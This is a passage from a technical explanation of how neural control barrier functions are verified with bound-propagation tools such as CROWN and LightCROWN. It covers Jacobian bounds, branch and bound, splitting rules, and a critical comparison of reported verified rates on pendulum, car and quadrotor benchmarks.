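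The methods also differ in which inputs they try. At a single state, the Lie derivative is linear in u, so some corner of the set of allowed inputs is always optimal. When each input has its own limits, Hu and colleagues find this corner without a search. In the convention used here, each uⱼ takes its upper limit if vⱼ is positive and its lower limit if vⱼ is negative. They use that corner for the whole box and choose again after each split. Zhang and colleagues try every corner on each region and accept the region if one passes. For ten inputs with two limits each, this means 1,024 attempts.

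Neither search considers inputs between the limits, which can be better for a whole region. If ∂B/∂ω lies between −0.1 and 0.2 for the pendulum, the guaranteed lower bound on the torque's contribution is −0.3 for a torque of 3, −0.6 for a torque of −3, and 0 for a torque of 0. At a single state, some corner is always optimal, but the guarantee for a region is the minimum over many states, and the input that maximizes it may lie between the limits. When the sign of vⱼ is uncertain, it therefore makes sense to also try uⱼ = 0, if allowed.

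A verifier can also put the best choice of input into the formula itself. When the system has one input, the largest value of vu is a V-shaped function of v with its corner at v = 0. For the pendulum it is 3|v|. CROWN needs a line below this V. If v can have either sign, the best such lines pass through the corner, with a slope s between the smallest and largest allowed inputs. The line sv is the value from applying u = s at every state in the region, so letting u vary with the state gains nothing over the best constant input until the verifier splits the region. However, optimising the slope, as α-CROWN does, searches for that constant input automatically, including values between the limits.

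### The verdict

The crudest method is enough to verify the region [1.4, 1.6]. The Lie derivative is at least 0.951 and B is at least −0.052, so with α(s) = s the left side of the invariance condition is at least 0.899. The choice of α doesn't matter because the Lie derivative alone has a positive lower bound. The tighter methods would be useful on a larger region or one with a smaller margin.

To refute the condition, the verifier reverses all the bounds. Vertovec and colleagues look for a state where the lower line for B is non-negative and an upper bound on the left side is negative. At such a state the condition is certainly false for the chosen α. This upper bound must hold for every allowed control input u. If one u fails on a region, another may succeed, and a proof needs only one that works. When neither check settles the question, the verifier has to split the region or tighten the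 bounds.

### Checking that the gradient does not vanish

On [1.4, 1.6] the Jacobian bounds exclude zero, so they also prove that the gradient is non-zero on the boundary, as Nagumo's theorem requires. The verifier doesn't need to locate the boundary exactly. With several state variables, it is enough for the bounds on one Jacobian entry to exclude zero.

Sometimes every entry's range contains zero although the gradient never vanishes. For example, if the boundary curves within the region, each entry may change sign at a different place. Splitting the region usually helps, but the invariance condition often gives a simpler proof. On the boundary, α(B(x)) is zero, so the left side of the condition equals the Lie derivative for the best input. If the verifier has proved that the left side is strictly positive, the Jacobian can't be zero there, because a zero Jacobian would make the Lie derivative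 zero. A positive margin on every region that contains part of the boundary therefore proves that the gradient doesn't vanish on the boundary, and a separate check is needed only where the margin is exactly zero.

This argument assumes that B is differentiable, which a ReLU network is not at its kinks.

### Entering the condition in α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN accepts boxes of states, while the invariance condition applies only to the states in a box with B(x) ≥ 0. Li and colleagues handle this by writing the condition as an implication. Let c(x) be the left side of the invariance condition with the best allowed input. The statement "if B(x) ≥ 0, then c(x) ≥ 0" is equivalent to

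B(x) < 0 or c(x) ≥ 0, for every x in the box.

This is provably equivalent to the control-barrier condition when the box contains the whole safe set and α is linear. The separation condition requires a separate query to check that B(x) < 0 on boxes that cover the forbidden states.

The user writes a PyTorch module that takes a batch of states and performs the following steps.

1. Evaluate the network to get B(x).
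2. Call the library's Jacobian operator on B. This operator, unlike PyTorch's ordinary automatic differentiation, makes the tool add the gradient nodes that it needs for bounding.
3. Compute f(x) and g(x) with ordinary arithmetic, and multiply by the Jacobian.
4. If there is a control input, evaluate the Lie derivative at each corner of the set of allowed inputs and take the maximum.
5. Add αB(x) to get c(x), and return B(x) and c(x) together as one tensor.

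The allowed inputs may form any bounded convex polytope, because a linear function over such a set always reaches its maximum at a corner. If a fixed controller, perhaps another neural network, determines the input, its output replaces the maximum in step 4, and the proof covers only that controller.

For the running example, the module returns B(x) and −xJ(x) + B(x). The user specifies the input box 1.4 ≤ x ≤ 1.6 and asks the tool to verify that the first output is below 0 or the second is above 0. With the lines used in this example, bound propagation gives a lower bound of 1.052 on the second output, the same as the McCormick method. This bound is above 0, so the box passes without splitting.

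The interface accepts only strict inequalities on the outputs, so the user has to check c(x) > 0 instead of c(x) ≥ 0. This is slightly stronger than the invariance condition, so a barrier function that satisfies the condition but has c(x) = 0 at some state will not pass. A successful check also proves that the gradient of a differentiable B doesn't vanish on the boundary, because c(x) > 0 there.

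An "or" between two inequalities is also hard to prove with bounds, because the tool accepts a box only if one of the two alternatives holds throughout it. If B is negative only on the left part of a box and c is positive only on the right part, the implication may hold at every state, but the tool still has to split the box. Users can reduce the number of such splits by returning the Lie derivative as a third output and adding "or the Lie derivative is above 0". This doesn't change the condition, because α(B(x)) is non-negative wherever B(x) ≥ 0. The extra alternative helps with boxes on the boundary, such as the cart's, where αB(x) is negative at a few states outside the safe set and lowers the lower bound on c.

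## Covering the state space and handling regions that fail

A verdict on one region covers only the states in it. To prove that B is a valid barrier function, the verifier must check regions that together contain every state to which a condition applies, and every region must pass. If even one region fails, the claim remains unproved. Different regions may pass with different control inputs.

### The states to cover

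The separation condition applies to the forbidden states. The invariance condition applies to the safe set, or only to its boundary in Nagumo's version. Nobody knows the safe set in advance, so verifiers usually start with one large box of states and cover all of it. The box must contain the whole safe set, as Li and colleagues require.

One way to ensure that a trajectory starting inside the box with B(x) ≥ 0 never leaves it is to prove that B is negative on the box's outer faces. Each face is itself a box with one dimension fewer, so CROWN can bound B on it. To leave, the trajectory would have to reach negative values of B, which the invariance condition rules out. In the running example, the faces are the points −3 and 3, where B is −0.46.

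If the safe set reaches a face, the system may leave the box through it and enter unchecked states. In the cart-pole benchmark of Vertovec and colleagues, the box limits the cart's velocity to between −3 and 3, but only the cart's position determines which states are forbidden. Their two conditions therefore don't require B to be negative at the velocity limits. For Lyapunov functions, Li and colleagues rule out such exits by also proving that the system moves inwards wherever the certified set meets a face. The same check would work for a barrier function, provided that each such state has a control input that satisfies both requirements.

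### Balls, boxes and simplices

Boxes can cover a region while sharing only their faces, but Euclidean balls must overlap to leave no gaps. The simplest cover by balls draws a ball through the corners of each cube in a regular grid. In the plane, each disc then has 1.57 times the area of its square. The ratio of the volumes is 2.7 in three dimensions, 17 in six, and 249 in ten. A honeycomb arrangement lowers the ratio in the plane to 1.21.

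The overlap also loosens the bounds. CROWN must bound B over the whole ball, including the parts outside the cube, so the exact range of a linear function is at least as wide on the ball as on the cube. If the function depends on only one of two state variables, its range is 41 per cent wider on the disc than on the square inside it. Euclidean balls are better suited to finding how far a conclusion holds around one particular state. Balls in the maximum norm are boxes, so they have none of these problems.

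Simplices also tile space. A simplex in n dimensions has n + 1 corners, so it is a triangle in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in three. The standard way to cut a box into simplices that share its main diagonal produces 2 simplices in two dimensions, 6 in three and 720 in six.

Vertovec and colleagues chose simplices because the invariance condition usually depends on several state variables jointly, which they think makes splitting boxes less effective. Cuts through a box are parallel to its faces, while cutting a simplex through the midpoint of its longest edge can produce slanted faces. Their main experiments compare the complete method with dReal, and this comparison does not show how much the simplices contribute.

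### Sorting regions by the bounds on B

CROWN's bounds on B are enough to settle many regions without any Jacobian bounds.

| Bounds on B over the region | If the states are forbidden | If the states are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound negative | Separation proved | Outside the safe set, nothing more to prove |
| Lower bound positive | Separation refuted | Inside the safe set and away from its boundary |
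| Neither | Undecided | May contain part of the boundary |

A verifier that uses Nagumo's version needs to check invariance only on the allowed regions in the last row. A verifier that uses the version with α must also check the regions inside the safe set.

Some regions contain both allowed and forbidden states. In one two-dimensional benchmark from Vertovec and colleagues, the forbidden states form a disc of radius 0.3, and no finite set of boxes or triangles fits a disc exactly. A verifier can treat every region that touches the disc as forbidden and require B to be negative throughout that region. This requirement is slightly stronger than the separation condition, but smaller regions reduce the difference. If B is negative on the whole region, the verifier doesn't need to check the invariance condition there.

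### Why corner signs can miss the boundary

Zhang and colleagues use less computation to select boundary cells for LightCROWN. They divide the state space into a grid, evaluate B at the corners of each cell and keep only the cells where B has opposite signs at two corners. They justify discarding the others by assuming that B is "approximately monotonic" on sufficiently small cells.

If B is monotonic in each variable, its largest and smallest values on a cell occur at corners, so the test is correct. Otherwise, the boundary can enter and leave a cell between two corners. In the running example, B is −0.27 at both ends of the interval from −2 to 2, so the test would discard that interval, although it contains the entire safe set.

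Such an error can lead to a false certificate. Consider a system with two state variables and the candidate

B(x₁, x₂) = |x₁ − 0.5| + x₂ − 0.25,

which a small ReLU network can represent exactly. The dynamics are x₁' = 0 and x₂' = −x₂, and the grid contains two unit squares, one directly above the other, that meet at x₂ = 0.

- On the upper square, with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, B is 0.25 at the two lower corners and 1.25 at the two upper ones. All four are positive, so the test discards this square.
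- On the lower square, with x₂ between −1 and 0, B is 0.25 at the upper corners and −0.75 at the lower ones. The test keeps this square.

The Lie derivative is −x₂, which is never negative on the lower square, so that square passes. But the boundary also runs through the upper square, where it forms a wedge with its tip at (0.5, 0.25) and the Lie derivative is negative. A trajectory that starts at (0.5, 0.5), where B is 0.25, moves straight down and leaves the safe set after 0.69 units of time. A verifier that kept and checked only the lower square would certify both squares, although the system leaves the safe set through the upper one.

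Bounds on B avoid the error. B ranges from −0.25 to 1.25 on the upper square, so any valid bounds contain zero and the verifier keeps the square. The corner test is also sound on any cell where the bounds on each Jacobian entry exclude zero, because B is then monotonic in every variable.

The assumption of near-monotonicity is more plausible on fine grids than on coarse ones. Zhang and colleagues use 600 cells per dimension for the pendulum, but only 6 for the six-dimensional quadrotor. Each quadrotor cell spans a sixth of the range of every state variable, so B could easily rise and fall between corners.

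Hu and colleagues describe their boundary boxes as all the grid cells that contain a zero of B, which they find by a grid search with 20 cells per dimension by default. Their theorem assumes that these boxes cover the entire boundary. Zhang and colleagues say their corner test follows Hu's procedure. If Hu's search does rely on corner signs, even a verified rate of 100 per cent proves the condition only on the selected boxes, and invariance would need a separate proof that those boxes cover the boundary.

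### Branch and bound

A fixed grid uses small cells everywhere, including places where one large cell would pass. Branch and bound starts with large regions and splits only those that remain undecided.

1. Put the initial regions on a list.
2. Take a batch of regions from the list and compute the bounds for all of them.
3. Remove every region on which the bounds prove the condition.
4. Search the remaining regions for a state that violates the condition. If the search finds one, stop and report "falsified".
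5. Split each remaining region and put the pieces back on the list.
6. If the list is empty, report "verified". If the time or the permitted number of splits has run out, report "unknown". Otherwise return to step 2.

In step 2, according to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of boxes simultaneously on a graphics processor.

For step 4, α,β-CROWN uses projected gradient descent. It starts from a large batch of states, moves each one in the direction that reduces the margin by which the condition holds, and returns any state that leaves the box to it. Suppose the forbidden states in the running example began at 1.5 and the search started at x = 2. B increases as x decreases, so the search moves left until it reaches 1.5, where B is 0.0245 and the state is a counterexample to the separation condition. The tool repeats its initial search on the smaller boxes, where a violation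 may be easier to find.

The algorithm needs a stopping rule because it may otherwise run forever. For example, if the inequality holds with equality at some state, the box containing that state may remain undecided however small it becomes. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2024) stops splitting a box once its radius reaches a set minimum. By default, α,β-CROWN stops refining its bounds after 360 seconds, and the user can change this limit or cap the number of iterations.

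A region that is still undecided at the end may satisfy the condition, because the algorithm has shown only that its bounds were too loose to prove the condition there. LightCROWN returns "UNSAFE" when it reaches its limit on splits, and Zhang and colleagues describe the remaining region as the place where the condition is violated, but the result doesn't establish a violation. Wang and colleagues state that a failure of their method doesn't invalidate the network.

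### Choosing where to split

The simplest rule halves a box along its longest edge, so the result depends on the units of the state variables. In the benchmark of Vertovec and colleagues, the cart-pole's state space has a width of 4.8 in position, 6 in velocity, 1.05 in angle and 4 in angular velocity. Starting from a box of this size, the rule makes eight cuts in the other three variables before it first cuts the angle, although all the sines and cosines in the dynamics depend on the angle. If the angle were in degrees instead of radians, its width would be 60 and the rule would cut it first.

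α,β-CROWN also offers a rule that uses the linear lower bound a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b on the expression to be proved positive. It splits the variable with the largest value of |aᵢ| times the width of the box in that variable. This product is the amount by which the bound changes across the box, and it doesn't depend on the units. Li and colleagues often prefer this rule but note that it doesn't always help.

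A small example shows why. Take

F(x₁, x₂) = 5x₁ + x₂² − x₂ + 0.3

with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 2. Its true minimum is 0.05. With the tangent to x₂² at the midpoint, the lower bound is 5x₁ + x₂ − 0.7, which falls to −0.7, so the check is inconclusive. The products are 5 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, and the rule splits x₁. But F is already linear in x₁, so the half with the smaller values of x₁ still has a lower bound of −0.7. The rule splits x₁ once more before it turns to x₂, and needs three splits in total. The longest-edge rule splits x₂ first. The midpoint tangents then give a lower bound of 0.05 on both halves, and the proof is complete after one split.

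The coefficient measures how much the bound varies across the box, but only the gap between the bound and the function makes the check inconclusive. In their work on approximating dynamics with neural networks, Mathiesen and colleagues target this gap directly by splitting the variable that contributes most to the Taylor remainder. For a barrier function, this splitting rule accounts for the error from the dynamics but not the errors from the network and its Jacobian.

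LightCROWN splits a box by halving every dimension at once, which produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes in n dimensions. For the six-dimensional quadrotor, each split creates 64 boxes that all need new bounds, even if halving one dimension would have been enough.

Linear constraints can sometimes remove the need to split a box. Li and colleagues mention an extension of α,β-CROWN that uses such constraints to cut away parts of the box. The upper line for B could serve as one. On the interval from 1.4 to 1.6 in the running example, this line is 0.02811 − 0.75891(x − 1.5), which is negative for x > 1.538. States beyond that point lie outside the safe set, so only the interval from 1.4 to 1.538 still needs the invariance check.

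### The running example on [0, 3]

The interval from 0 to 3 contains the centre of the safe set, its right-hand boundary and forbidden states. The first neuron's input runs from 1 to 4 and the second's from −1 to 2. Their derivatives lie in [0.0013, 0.4200] and [0.0707, 1], so the interval recursion gives

0.0013 − 1 = −0.999 ≤ J(x) ≤ 0.4200 − 0.0707 = 0.349.

The dynamics −x lie between −3 and 0, and the upper bound on J is 0.349, so the lower bound on the Lie derivative is −3 × 0.349 = −1.05. This bound is inconclusive, although the true Lie derivative is never negative. The bound is loose because the upper bound on J combines the first neuron's derivative at x = 0 with the second's at x = 3, and the multiplication then pairs the result with −3, the value of the dynamics at x = 3.

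One split at the midpoint is enough to settle the interval. The table shows the interval bounds before and after it.

| Interval | Bounds on B | Bounds on J | Lower bound on the Lie derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 3] | [−0.702, 1.261] | [−0.999, 0.349] | −1.05 |
| [0, 1.5] | [−0.201, 1.248] | [−0.973, 0] | 0 |
| [1.5, 3] | [−0.477, 0.037] | [−0.785, −0.044] | 0.066 |

On the left half, the first neuron's largest derivative and the second's smallest both occur at x = 0, where they are equal, so the upper bound on J is exactly zero. On the right half, J is at most −0.044 and x is at least 1.5, so −Jx is at least 0.066.

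Both halves pass for every choice of α, because α(B(x)) is at least zero wherever the condition applies.

The bound of exactly 0 on the left half leaves no room for rounding errors and would fail a test for strict positivity. But CROWN's bounds on B show that B is at least 0.024 on [0, 1.5], so with α(s) = s the left side of the invariance condition is also at least 0.024.

The term α(B(x)) is needed when a region contains x = 0 in its interior. On the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, the interval method gives a lower bound of −0.013 on the Lie derivative. Shrinking the interval brings this bound closer to zero but never to zero, because both x and J change sign at x = 0. Adding α(B(x)) with α(s) = s makes the lower bound positive, since B is at least 0.93 on this interval.

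The interval [−3, 0] is the mirror image of [0, 3] and passes after one split at −1.5. The bounds on the four resulting intervals prove invariance on all of [−3, 3]. The separation condition needs no splits, because one bound proves it on [2, 3] and another proves it on [−3, −2].

### Why the number of regions grows with the dimension

Dividing each of n state variables into N parts produces Nⁿ cells. Zhang and colleagues use grids of 360,000 cells for the two-dimensional pendulum, 125,000 for the three-dimensional car and 46,656 for the six-dimensional quadrotor. At the pendulum's resolution of 600 cells per dimension, the quadrotor would need about 5 × 10¹⁶ cells.

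The required box size depends on the margin and on how tight the bounds are. Suppose the condition holds with a margin of 0.01, and a linear bound on a box of width w has an error of w². A box passes once w is 0.1, so an n-dimensional region with sides of length 1 needs 10ⁿ boxes. If interval bounds have an error of w instead, the width has to be 0.01 and the region needs 100ⁿ boxes. The counts are 100 and 10,000 in two dimensions, and a million and a trillion in six.

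Branch and bound reduces the number of boxes by using small ones only where the margin is small. Vertovec and colleagues found that their meshes were finest where B or the left side of the invariance condition was close to zero, and could stay coarse elsewhere. But in n dimensions the boundary of the safe set has n − 1 dimensions, so covering it at a resolution of N boxes per dimension still takes on the order of Nⁿ⁻¹ boxes. Wang and colleagues describe the worst-case complexity of their method as exponential in the dimension, although selective splitting helps in practice.

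### Repairing or retraining a candidate that fails

When a region fails, the engineer first has to find out whether the bounds are too loose or the network violates the barrier condition. If the search has found no counterexample, tighter bounds or further splits may be enough. If it has found one at a state with B(x) > 0, a steeper α may remove the violation, and the verifier can test the new α by reusing all its bounds on B and J.

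When the separation condition fails, subtracting a positive constant C from B sometimes repairs it, as Hu and colleagues mention. The subtraction shrinks the safe set to the states where the old B was at least C. If the forbidden states in the running example began at 1.5, B would be 0.0245 there. Subtracting 0.03 moves the edge of the safe set from 1.53 to 1.49 and makes B negative on all forbidden states. The Jacobian doesn't change, so neither do the bounds on the Lie derivative. In this example those bounds are non-negative on all of [−3, 3], so the smaller set is also forward invariant. In general, a smaller set may not be invariant, so the verifier has to check the new boundary.

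A real violation of the invariance condition on the boundary usually requires retraining. In counterexample-guided training, the verifier adds the violating states to the training data, the network is retrained, and the process repeats until verification succeeds. According to Li and colleagues, this method typically needs a carefully designed initial network, and the result may still be difficult to verify. Correcting the network at individual states does little to make it easier to bound between those states.

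Wang and colleagues build branch and bound into the training loop. They add states to the training set from boxes on which the verifier cannot prove the conditions. Some of these states may already satisfy the conditions, since the verifier can fail on a box that contains no violation. Training on them can still help, because the loss requires the invariance inequality to hold with a small positive margin, and a larger margin makes a box easier to verify.

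The loss also has to prevent the trivial solution in which B is negative everywhere and the safe set is empty. Wang and colleagues do this by training the network towards the equation

min{ρ(x) − B(x), max over u of J(x)(f(x) + g(x)u) + γB(x)} = 0,

where ρ(x) is the distance from an allowed state to the nearest forbidden one and γ is a positive constant. Neither term may be negative, so B can't exceed that distance and must satisfy the invariance condition with α(s) = γs. At least one term must also be zero, which keeps B from being smaller than necessary. For B(x) = −1 the second term is −γ, so the equation fails at every allowed state. The intended solution describes the largest set in which the system can remain safe indefinitely.

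They tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a two-dimensional navigation task. They report that, for a nonlinear system with control inputs, it certified a network with a larger safe set than earlier neural methods produced.

### Training on regions instead of states

Certified training puts the verifier's bounds into the loss. CROWN's bounds are differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve the bounds. In the method Li and colleagues describe, the training set consists of boxes that cover the state space. For each box, the verifier computes a lower bound on the expression that has to be positive. The box's loss is zero if the bound is non-negative and otherwise equals the bound's distance below zero. If training cannot raise the bound on a box far enough, the procedure replaces that box with its two halves.

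In the running example, a loss that uses the interval bound on the Lie derivative is 1.05 on [0, 3], even though B is valid. Training on this interval without splitting it would change a correct network just to make it easier to bound. After the split at 1.5, the loss is zero on both halves, so the weights can stay as they are.

Li and colleagues report that, for a planar quadrotor, a model from certified training was five times faster to verify than one from counterexample-guided training. They recommend keeping the loss on counterexamples as an additional safeguard, because smaller boxes also make counterexamples easier to find.

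The set-based training of Kranzlmüller and colleagues, in which a loss of zero is a proof, rests on the same principle. A small but nonzero loss is not a proof on its own, because all of it may come from a single set. The sets also have to cover every state where the conditions apply, so their number can grow exponentially with the dimension, as in verification, and training has to recompute their bounds each time the weights change.

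## How tight the bounds are in practice

The number of regions a verifier has to examine depends on how close its bounds are to the true values. On the running example, we can compute the true values and measure the gap directly. For a network with several inputs, we don't know the true minimum over a region, so researchers estimate it by evaluating the network at many states, or running gradient descent from several starting points, and keeping the smallest value they find. The true minimum lies between the verifier's lower bound and this value, so the bound is too low by at most their difference.

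On the interval from 1.4 to 1.6, CROWN's lower bound on B is −0.0517. Evaluating B at 1.55 gives −0.0126, so the bound is at most 0.0391 too low. The true gap is only 0.0037, because B's minimum on the interval is −0.0480, at 1.6. A large difference between the bound and the lowest value found can therefore mean that the bound is loose or that the search didn't get close to the minimum.

### Verified rates and region counts

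Papers on barrier functions more often report the verified rate, the share of examined regions where the method proved the condition. This rate amounts to a proof only if it is 100 per cent and the regions cover everything they should.

The rate also depends on the grid. If the condition fails on one short stretch of the boundary, every box that touches it must fail, so on a coarse grid the failing boxes cover far more of the boundary than the stretch itself. A finer grid raises the rate even though the network hasn't changed.

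A low verified rate can come from loose bounds or from a network that violates the condition. To tell these apart, Hu and colleagues sample states in the boundary boxes to look for violations. No sound verifier can pass a box that contains a violating state, so the share of boxes where sampling finds none is a ceiling on the verified rate. They call this ceiling unsound because sampling can miss violations, but a missed violation only makes the ceiling too high. No sound verifier can exceed it as long as the violations found are genuine.

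When a proof succeeds, the number of regions it needed is a better measure of tightness than the time it took, because the count doesn't depend on the hardware, though it does depend on the splitting rule and the number of state variables.

### Halving the radius

The table shows how far several lower bounds lie below the true minimum on balls around x = 1.5 with radii 0.1 and 0.05.

| Lower bound | Gap at radius 0.1 | Gap at radius 0.05 | Reduction |
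|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN, on B | 0.0037 | 0.0009 | about fourfold |
| Interval bound propagation, on B | 0.0054 | 0.0027 | twofold |
| Linear bounds, on J | 0.0040 | 0.0009 | about fourfold |
| Interval recursion, on J | 0.0106 | 0.0053 | twofold |
| Interval multiplication, on the Lie derivative | 0.153 | 0.080 | about twofold |

The fourfold reductions come from the error in approximating a curve with a line. If a neuron's input has a range of width w, a chord or a midpoint tangent differs from the activation function by at most cw²/8, where c is the largest absolute value of the function's second derivative on that range. Halving the radius halves w and divides the error by four. For the second neuron at radius 0.1, w is 0.2 and c is 0.76, so the formula gives 0.0038, and the tangent's actual error is 0.0037.

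Interval methods combine values from opposite ends of the region, so their gaps depend on how much each neuron changes across it. The gap in the lower bound on B is exactly the change in the first neuron's output, which is roughly proportional to the radius. The gap in J has the same cause, and multiplying by the dynamics increases it to 0.153 in the Lie derivative.

In a ReLU network, if the kink lies in the middle of a neuron's input range, the upper line is w/4 above the graph at the kink, so halving the radius only halves this error. But many neurons become stable as the ball shrinks, and once all of them are stable, the network is linear on the ball and CROWN is exact. A neuron's derivative may still be anything from 0 to 1 as long as the box contains the kink, however small the box is.

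### Depth, width and large weights

Interval bounds get looser as layers get wider because interval methods add up the neurons' variations as if they all pushed the next neuron's input in the same direction. Suppose each of 64 neurons varies by d over the region and feeds into the next layer with a weight of 1/8 or −1/8. Interval bound propagation gives the next neuron's input a range of 64 × d/8 = 8d. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the directions the neurons vary in, most of the contributions cancel and the input typically varies by about d. Each further layer of this kind multiplies the overestimate by about eight.

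CROWN keeps much of this cancellation but loses accuracy with depth. The lines in one layer make the pre-activation bounds of the next layer slightly too wide. That layer's lines must then hold over a wider range, so they fit less closely and widen the bounds of the layer after it. The Jacobian bounds lose more accuracy than the value bounds because every extra layer adds another uncertain factor to the product.

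Doubling a first-layer weight has the same effect on its neuron as doubling the radius of the ball. For a smooth activation, it roughly quadruples the error of the linear bounds and doubles that of the interval bounds, as long as the neuron stays away from the flat ends of its graph. With very large weights, the neuron behaves like a step, and no line fits a step well until the region is narrower than the step. The spike at x = 2.5 that a million samples missed has weights of ten million and is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ wide. Starting from the interval [−3, 3], a verifier would need roughly 25 halvings to isolate it. This takes little work in one dimension because the bounds become tight on every piece that doesn't contain the spike. A sound verifier can't report success without resolving the remaining piece.

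### Tanh networks compared with dReal

Vertovec and colleagues tested their linear bounds on six systems with two to four state variables. They used tanh networks, which gave them the largest invariant sets, and fixed α(s) = s throughout. For comparison, they ran the SMT solver dReal on the same trained networks. Their computer had a 2016 consumer graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory.

| Hidden layers | Regions examined | Time with linear bounds | Time with dReal |
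|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

The linear bounds certified all six networks completely. The last two rows appear to be the two benchmarks with a control input, because those were added to demonstrate the control term. The row with three million regions is therefore almost certainly the cart-pole, the only system with four state variables.

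Dividing the time by the number of regions separates the effect of network size from that of dimension. The networks with two layers of 64 neurons took between 0.7 and 1.6 milliseconds per region. The largest network, which has 16 times as many weights between its hidden layers, took about 16 milliseconds per region but needed fewer regions than one of the smaller networks.

The cart-pole took a long time to verify because it needed many simplices. Each split replaces one simplex with two, so about half of the three million simplices examined were not split further. One and a half million simplices in four dimensions correspond to about 35 divisions per axis. The same calculation gives about 48 per axis for the two-dimensional system with a control input. The cart-pole's bounds were therefore not noticeably looser, and the extra work came from having two more state variables. At 35 divisions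 per axis, a system with six state variables would need 1.8 billion simplices, which would take about a month on the same computer at the same speed per simplex.

These results show what the method can do with networks that have enough margin. Because all six candidates passed, the results don't indicate how often a typical trained network has that much margin.

### ReLU networks compared with interval methods

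Hu and colleagues used ReLU networks for three robots that have to avoid a rectangular obstacle in a 4 m by 4 m square. The robots were a point robot controlled by its acceleration, a planar quadrotor, and a Dubins car, which steers and drives forwards or backwards. The networks had hidden layers of 16, 64 and 16 neurons, and the grid had 20 cells per axis.

They compared their method, which keeps the dynamics as a function of the state, with two methods that reduce everything to intervals. NNCB-IBP doesn't split boxes, and Wang and colleagues' branch-and-bound verifier had the same limit on splits as the new method. The table gives the verified rates in per cent, with α(s) = 0.1s before the arrow and α(s) = s after it.

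| System | State variables | Intervals, no splitting | Intervals with splitting | Dynamics as a function of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | 3 | 44.6 → 42.5 | 61.7 → 44.8 | 70.0 → 70.6 |
| Point robot | 4 | 28.0 → 23.7 | 38.4 → 31.7 | 40.4 → 39.1 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 30.1 → 24.9 | 31.4 → 29.0 | 35.4 → 34.1 |

A steeper α lowers the rates of the interval methods because they replace B(x) in the term αB(x) with the lowest value B might take anywhere in the box. On a box that contains part of the boundary, this value is never positive, so a steeper α can only make the check harder until the verifier splits the box. The new method lets αB(x) vary with the state, so the term can compensate for a low Lie derivative at states inside the safe set.

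The boxes that the interval methods failed to verify for the car lay mostly in front of it, where it is most likely to hit something. The margin is probably smallest there, so loose bounds matter most.

Splitting makes a large difference on coarse grids. With α(s) = 0.5s, the new method verified 32.9 per cent of the car's boxes on a grid of 10 cells per axis without splitting, and 50.7 per cent with it. On a grid of 100 cells per axis, it verified 95.3 per cent without splitting and 96.3 per cent with it. Most of the boxes that needed splitting on the coarse grid evidently needed it only because they were too large.

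In another experiment on the car, Hu and colleagues removed the limit on splitting and set α(s) = 0.1s. Both their method and the interval method eventually verified every boundary box. The slowest runs took roughly 15 seconds for a small network, two minutes for the default one and six minutes for a large one. The default network's verified rate of 70.0 per cent at the same α was therefore probably low because of the limit on splitting, not a defect in the network.

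The interval method was sometimes faster on the large network. Its bounds are looser, so it needs more splits, but each box takes less computation. When the network is large and the grid is already fine, the time saved on each box can outweigh the time spent on extra splits.

### What exact derivative ranges gain

Zhang and colleagues tested LightCROWN, which computes the exact range of each activation derivative, on an inverted pendulum, a Dubins car and a planar quadrotor. Each barrier function had one hidden layer of tanh neurons, with 6 for the pendulum, 64 for the car and 8 for the quadrotor. They built their CROWN baseline from Hu and colleagues' code by removing the parts that work only for ReLU.

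They trained each network in two ways. Regular training uses the sampled states as they are. Adversarial training first moves each sampled state a short distance to where it violates the conditions most, then adjusts the weights for the new state. The table gives the verified rates in per cent for different slopes of α.

| System and training | Method | Slope 0 | Slope 0.1 | Slope 0.2 | Slope 0.5 |
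|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, regular | CROWN baseline | 83.4 | 50.5 | 44.9 | 42.5 |
| Car, regular | LightCROWN | 86.0 | 47.9 | 44.5 | 42.0 |
| Car, adversarial | CROWN baseline | 75.6 | 75.5 | 71.8 | 67.2 |
| Car, adversarial | LightCROWN | 90.5 | 88.5 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Quadrotor, regular | CROWN baseline | 48.8 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.0 |
| Quadrotor, regular | LightCROWN | 71.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.8 |
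| Quadrotor, adversarial | CROWN baseline | 37.5 | 29.4 | 23.4 | 13.6 |
| Quadrotor, adversarial | LightCROWN | 92.8 | 87.3 | 79.0 | 44.7 |

The largest gain is on the adversarially trained quadrotor. With slope 0, LightCROWN verified 92.8 per cent of the boxes and the baseline verified 37.5 per cent. If LightCROWN's code is sound, the condition holds on every box LightCROWN verified, so the baseline failed on at least 55 per cent of the boxes only because its bounds were too loose. LightCROWN was also faster, taking 903 seconds compared with the baseline's 1,503.

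With slope 0.5 its rate fell to 44.7 per cent, but the network is no less safe. Slope 0 corresponds to Nagumo's version of the condition, and a positive slope only makes the check stricter at the states in each boundary box that lie outside the safe set.

On the pendulum, the methods hardly differed. With regular training and slope 0, LightCROWN and the baseline each verified 91.1 per cent of the boxes, compared with 90.8 per cent for Wang and colleagues' verifier. The grid had 600 cells per axis, so the boxes were small enough for all the bounds to be tight. The boxes that none of the methods could verify probably contain real violations or states where the margin is almost zero.

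The abstract reports success rates of up to 100 per cent, but the highest rate in the comparison of the three systems is 99.3 per cent, for the adversarially trained pendulum. None of the networks compared has a complete proof.

### Can a tighter method verify fewer boxes?

Zhang and colleagues state that their derivative bounds are "provably tighter than or equal to" those of CROWN, and that this makes the Jacobian bounds tighter. The results for regular training contradict this. With slope 0.1, LightCROWN verified 47.9 per cent of the car's boxes, while the baseline verified 50.5 per cent. LightCROWN also verified slightly less than the baseline on the car with slopes 0.2 and 0.5, and on the quadrotor with slope 0.5.

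If LightCROWN's bounds on the Jacobian were at least as tight as the baseline's on every box, LightCROWN would pass every box that the baseline passes, given the same dynamics, bounds on B and splitting rule. This is because narrowing the range of the Jacobian cannot lower the formula's lower bound on the Lie derivative.

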